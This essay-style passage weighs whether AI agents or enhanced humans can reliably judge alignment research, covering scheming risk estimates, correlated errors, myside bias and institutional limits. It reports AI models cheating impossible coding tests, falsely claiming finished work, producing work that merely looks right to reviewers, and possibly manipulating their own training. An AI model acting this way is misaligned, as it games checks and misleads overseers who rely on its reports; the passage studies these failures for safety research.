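Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which each generation of AI agents helps align the next. Before a developer deploys a new agent, researchers combine all their evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the agent is scheming. The assessment could be confidently wrong even if the agents doing the research have no hidden aims.

Two parts of the work are especially hard to check. One is judging how much researchers can learn about the real system from indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on deliberately misaligned models. The other is combining results whose errors may be correlated. Bowkis and colleagues expect systematic mistakes in both, whether people do the work themselves or train an AI on human judgments.

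Physicists have often judged badly, but physics progressed because people could test hypotheses and drop the ones that failed. This works less well in psychology, where hypotheses are harder to test. Alignment researchers have no safe way to run a decisive experiment.

Even work on ordinary failures has a gap between test and reality. Chen and colleagues describe the benchmarks in their August study as only a proxy for how a model behaves after release, and they didn't test whether their fixes would survive extensive further training on other tasks. A team with enough computing power could run that test, but more benchmark scores would not fully show how a model behaves after release.

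Some arithmetic shows why linked errors matter so much. Take the ten hypothetical papers that all rest on one theory of how models behave. Suppose the chance of scheming is 50 percent before anyone reads them, and each paper's result is twice as likely if the model is not scheming. If the papers were independent, the odds against scheming would be 2¹⁰ to 1, which is a risk of about 0.1 percent. Now suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case the results are worthless and the risk is still 50 percent. The overall risk is then:

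0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5.1%

Another 90 papers based on the same theory could not bring the risk below 5 percent. Reducing the doubt about the theory from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower the risk to about 0.6 percent. So a researcher who noticed that the papers shared a theory and found a way to test it would contribute far more than a large staff writing more papers.

More intelligent people would probably be better at noticing such links between results, but they couldn't find them all by comparing papers. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, a group of results can be linked even when no two of them are. For example, when two fair coins are tossed, how the first lands, how the second lands and whether they match are three facts. Any two of them are independent, but together those two determine the third. Ten papers form 45 pairs and 1,013 groups of two or more, while a hundred papers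 form about 10³⁰ groups. The links can also change suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, every result that depended on it being unable to do so would fail at once.

### Which errors come only from AI

Refusing AI assistance does remove some sources of error. An AI trained on human approval learns to produce work that looks right to reviewers, so the remaining errors tend to be the ones reviewers miss. An AI may also make mistakes that a person would not, such as naming a test for scheming "scheming_test.py" when the tested model might see the file name. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they are likely to make the same errors. They can also write more than people have time to review, and later systems may use arguments that nobody can follow.

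AI systems also misreport their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures for two models from the first half of 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45 percent of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 percent of samples.

Enhanced people might bring back some of these problems. The table's last column is an inference, because Bowkis and colleagues compare only AI agents and unenhanced people.

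| Source of error | Ordinary people | AI agents | Enhanced people |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safe test of what matters | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shared assumptions and methods | Yes | Yes | Yes, though they may notice more |
| Pressure to look right to reviewers | Some, from careers and grants | Strong, from training | Some |
| Mistakes unlike human ones | No | Yes | Probably few |
| Researchers who are too alike | Somewhat | Very, if they share weights | More than usual, if they train together |
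| Too much work to review | Sometimes | Yes | Less than with AI |
| Arguments reviewers can't follow | Rarely | Increasingly | Often, for ordinary reviewers |

Safer ways to experiment would help here. Bowkis and colleagues suggest practicing on problems with known answers, such as finished research projects that the agents under test have never seen. In another proposed exercise, one team has an AI hide errors in a collection of papers, and a second team tries to find them. Unaided researchers could run this exercise too by planting the errors themselves. Giving the same papers to ordinary and enhanced reviewers would show how much ability improves reviewing before anyone had to rely on it.

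Reviewers can also draw a network showing which conclusions depend on which assumptions, as engineers do for some safety cases. Or they can use the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see a summary of the group's answers and revise their own. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that better procedures will be enough, because human judgment has limits. Enhancement might raise those limits, but people would still need exercises like these to find out where the limits are.

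### Recognizing one's own mistakes

Yudkowsky and Soares expect enhancement to reduce researchers' overconfidence as well as raise their limits. On the If Anyone Builds It website, they argue that people today are not intelligent enough for their confidence in an alignment solution to be good evidence that it works. They compare people today to alchemists, who were reliably fooled about whether they were learning to make gold. Enhanced people might notice when they were rationalizing, and might stop expecting clever ideas to work when they don't. They would still make plenty of mistakes, but would not be systematically overconfident, even in an unfamiliar field.

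If intelligence has this effect, some of it should be visible among people alive today.

There is good evidence that more intelligent people make better estimates. In *IQ, Genes, and Miscalibrated Expectations* (2025), the economist Chris Dawson took 3,946 people over 50 in England who had estimated their chances of living to certain ages, and compared their answers with official life tables. According to the University of Bath's *New IQ research shows why smarter people make better decisions* (2025), people in the lowest 2.5 percent for IQ made errors more than twice as large as people in the top 2.5 percent did. Dawson found the same result using genetic variants linked to IQ, which suggests that ability is part of the cause.

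If scores follow a bell curve, these two groups are about 70 IQ points apart on average. Even with that advantage, the top group still made errors. Extending the trend by another few dozen points would make the errors smaller, but it would not produce people who are right whenever they expect to be.

Estimating a life span is also very different from judging a theory one has worked on for ten years. *Myside bias* is the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in favor of what one wants to be true. Stanovich and Toplak (2023), in *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, report that almost every other bias they studied is weaker in more intelligent people. Myside bias is much less related to intelligence, and people who score high on tests of open-mindedness show about as much of it as everyone else. Two later studies, in *Who Falls for Misinformation and Why?*, compared myside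 bias with 15 measures of individual differences and found no reliable link with any of them.

Stanovich and Toplak suggest that the kind of belief makes the difference. For example, someone might argue that all living things need water, roses need water, and therefore roses are living things. The conclusion is true but doesn't follow, and more intelligent people are better at noticing this. They only have to set aside a plain fact about roses. A conviction that involves one's values or sense of self is much harder to set aside, especially if no observation could settle it. The bias also seems to depend more on the belief than on the person, since someone who is very biased about one topic may not be about another.

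An alignment theorist holds both kinds of belief. Other people can check whether a lemma follows from a definition, but it is much harder to check the claim that the definition captures what people mean by harm, and after a decade of work that claim may have become a conviction. Most research on myside bias concerns politics and social issues, so it may not apply fully to scientists judging technical work. But it gives little reason to expect more intelligence to fix the problem.

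An influential theory went further and held that good reasoners are more biased because they are better at defending their own side. *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* (Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand, 2023) tested this on 2,355 Americans. Participants interpreted results from an imaginary study on a subject such as gun control. For example, suppose gun deaths fell in 200 of 300 cities with a ban and in 90 of 100 cities without one. Deaths fell in more cities with a ban, but the correct comparison is 67 percent with a ban against 90 percent without one.

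People who were better with numbers did better on this task whether or not the right answer suited their politics, so the theory failed. However, participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the answer suited them, and skill with numbers did not reduce that gap. *Motivated reasoning about climate change* reports a slightly more hopeful result. More numerate participants judged two made-up studies more evenly, but the data did not settle whether they favored their own side less.

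More intelligent people may also be slightly worse at seeing their own biases. In *Hypothesized drivers of the bias blind spot*, Mandel, Collins and colleagues (2022) asked people how prone they and the average participant were to various biases. Most rated themselves as less prone, and in the second experiment this gap grew with ability, with a correlation of 0.20. But more able people were in fact less prone to some of the biases. Mandel and colleagues also suspect that much of the effect comes from the task's wording, which described people in general as biased. This is weak evidence against Yudkowsky and Soares.

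### Experts and their own work

Evidence on how researchers judge their own papers is more directly relevant. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022), in *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*, surveyed authors who had submitted papers to NeurIPS 2021, a leading machine learning conference. The survey included the conference's acceptance rate in recent years, about 21 percent. The median author still gave their own paper a 70 percent chance of acceptance, and the conference accepted 25.8 percent of papers. Among authors who gave their paper more than a 35 percent chance, confidence had no relation to whether the paper was accepted.

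Acceptance is a poor measure of whether a paper is right. Reviewers often disagree, and even coauthors disagreed about a third of the time on which of their joint papers was better. This disagreement can explain why authors could not predict which papers would be accepted, but not why they expected almost three times as many acceptances as they got. Authors invited to review other papers for the conference were better calibrated, though still overconfident. Those invited to the more senior role of overseeing reviewers were no better calibrated than ordinary reviewers. Experience may help up to a point, but the survey did not measure intelligence.

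Einstein had the same trouble in 1936, when he became convinced that gravitational waves do not exist, although his own theory predicts them. Physics Today's *Einstein versus the Physical Review* recounts that he also convinced his assistant, Leopold Infeld, that the argument was valid. The journal sent the paper to the cosmologist H. P. Robertson, who criticized it in his referee report. The error probably came from an unsuitable choice of coordinates, so Einstein was wrong even about mathematics that could be checked.

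Accepting an error can take much longer. In 1998, another mathematician published a counterexample to a result by Vladimir Voevodsky, who later won the Fields Medal. Voevodsky was sure his result was right until the fall of 2013, he wrote in *Univalent Foundations* (2014). By then he had turned to a proof checker. He told Nautilus that the more original an idea is, the more work it takes to verify it oneself (*In Mathematics, Mistakes Aren't What They Used to Be*).

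These two cases show that someone can be extraordinarily good at finding ideas without being as good at judging them. Enhancement might improve the first ability much more than the second. The cases don't refute Yudkowsky and Soares, whose claim is about people beyond Einstein's level.

Proof checkers and independent critics already help with this. Enhanced researchers could also record their confidence in checkable predictions and track how often they are right. If they were certain of 300 separate claims and all 300 were true, we could be about 95 percent confident that their error rate on such claims was below 1 percent. Showing that it was below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 claims, all of them true. Even that record would cover only checkable claims, where ability already seems to help most.

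### Questions about values

Alignment researchers also face questions for which nobody agrees on what would count as a right answer. Suppose an AI could bring about a future with 1 million people who each have a well-being of 100, or one with 10 million people who each have a well-being of 20. The larger population has twice the total well-being, and the smaller one has five times the average. People disagree about which number matters, if either does, and no measurement can settle the disagreement.

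Views about which values to follow are, in Stanovich and Toplak's terms, beliefs that facts can influence but not verify. For example, we can test whether health care is the second largest item in the US federal budget, but not whether Americans spend too much on it. People also treat some values as sacred and can get angry just thinking about trading them away. Myside bias is therefore likely to be strongest on questions about values.

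Wei Dai, who has worked on decision theory, argues that alignment research includes philosophical problems, and that the research will have to wait for humans to solve them if AI systems are not competent at philosophy. Dai sees two ways to ease this, which are to make AI systems better philosophers or to pause AI development. A pause would give people more time for the research and for improving their own intelligence, rationality and philosophy. Only the pause is available without AI assistance.

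More intelligent philosophers might show that two widely held principles contradict each other, or turn a vague question into a mathematical one, as Garrabrant and colleagues did for beliefs about unproved statements. But people would still have to decide whether the mathematics answers the original question. In sciences like biology and physics, Carlsmith expects market pressure to help resolve difficulties in evaluating research. A company with a bad theory of a disease will eventually have a drug that doesn't work, but philosophers face no similar penalty for a bad theory of ethics.

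Developers may be able to postpone some of these questions by building an AI that carries out limited tasks and leaves decisions about values to people. But they would still face ARC's problem of defining when the AI is manipulating its user.

Time would probably help more than speed, especially if people used it to argue with others who don't share their convictions. If bias depends more on the belief than on the person, critics with different beliefs can see weaknesses that a group's own members miss. This is a problem for a small enhanced team, because choosing members for visible altruism, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, may also select people with similar values. Their values could also drift as their intelligence rises. Even if the team found a brilliant answer, it would still have to persuade everyone else who would have to live with the result.

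### Access and institutions

Other barriers lie outside the researchers. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a 2026 position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, argues that structural barriers are the main obstacle to useful automated research, and that progress depends on building institutional capacity. It criticizes the idea that alignment research is limited mainly by capability. If that idea were right, AI systems would speed up the research as they became more capable and more dangerous. For this reason, some forecasters expect most alignment work to happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months.

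The argument is about AI researchers, but an enhanced person without a computer cluster or permission to examine a model would be stuck in the same way. The argument probably goes too far as a claim about all alignment research. In Anthropic's supervision experiment, the institution had already supplied the problem, the score and the computing power, and the agents then made much faster progress than two people had. Better access also wouldn't help ARC understand its 432-parameter model. Structural barriers matter most when researchers know what they want to try but can't do it.

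Enhanced researchers could still stall for lack of access to frontier models. A participant in the online discussion *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* points out that Anthropic says it needs to build frontier systems to do safety research on them. If Anthropic is right, alignment experiments will need more and more computing power as models grow. This would hardly affect agent foundations research, but it would affect work on training. Enhanced researchers outside the companies would be limited to older models, whatever their ability.

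Suppose a team has to try ten ways of pretraining a model, each run takes two months, and each depends on the results of the last. The runs take 20 months however fast the team thinks. If better judgment reduced the number of runs to four, they would take eight months. If the runs didn't depend on one another and the team had enough computing power to do all ten at once, they would take two months. Extra computers could therefore save more time than extra intelligence, but only for experiments that people can design in advance.

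Institutions also have to recognize a good answer. Yudkowsky (2023) wrote in *I no longer believe that this civilization as it stands* that, without first enhancing human intelligence, even 30 to 50 years of hard work would not be enough to solve alignment, because society and its academic bureaucracy can't tell real alignment work from bogus work. MIRI's record offers some support for this view, since expert opinion of its research changed greatly within a year.

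If officials and company leaders can't tell which ordinary researchers are right, they may find it even harder when two enhanced researchers disagree. They could defer to whoever has the best record on questions with known answers, but that record may not predict who is right about the questions they most need to decide. Enhancing the officials as well would take a much larger program.

More staff could help somewhat here. Independent teams could repeat important experiments, and people who understand both the research and the institution could explain disagreements to decision-makers. Outside reviewers would also need access to the evidence, which readers of METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic largely lacked.

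Ordinary people would also have to design the institution that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on to prevent a power grab. If enhancement starts with embryos, ordinary people would have to enforce the halt for decades before the first enhanced researchers finished their training.
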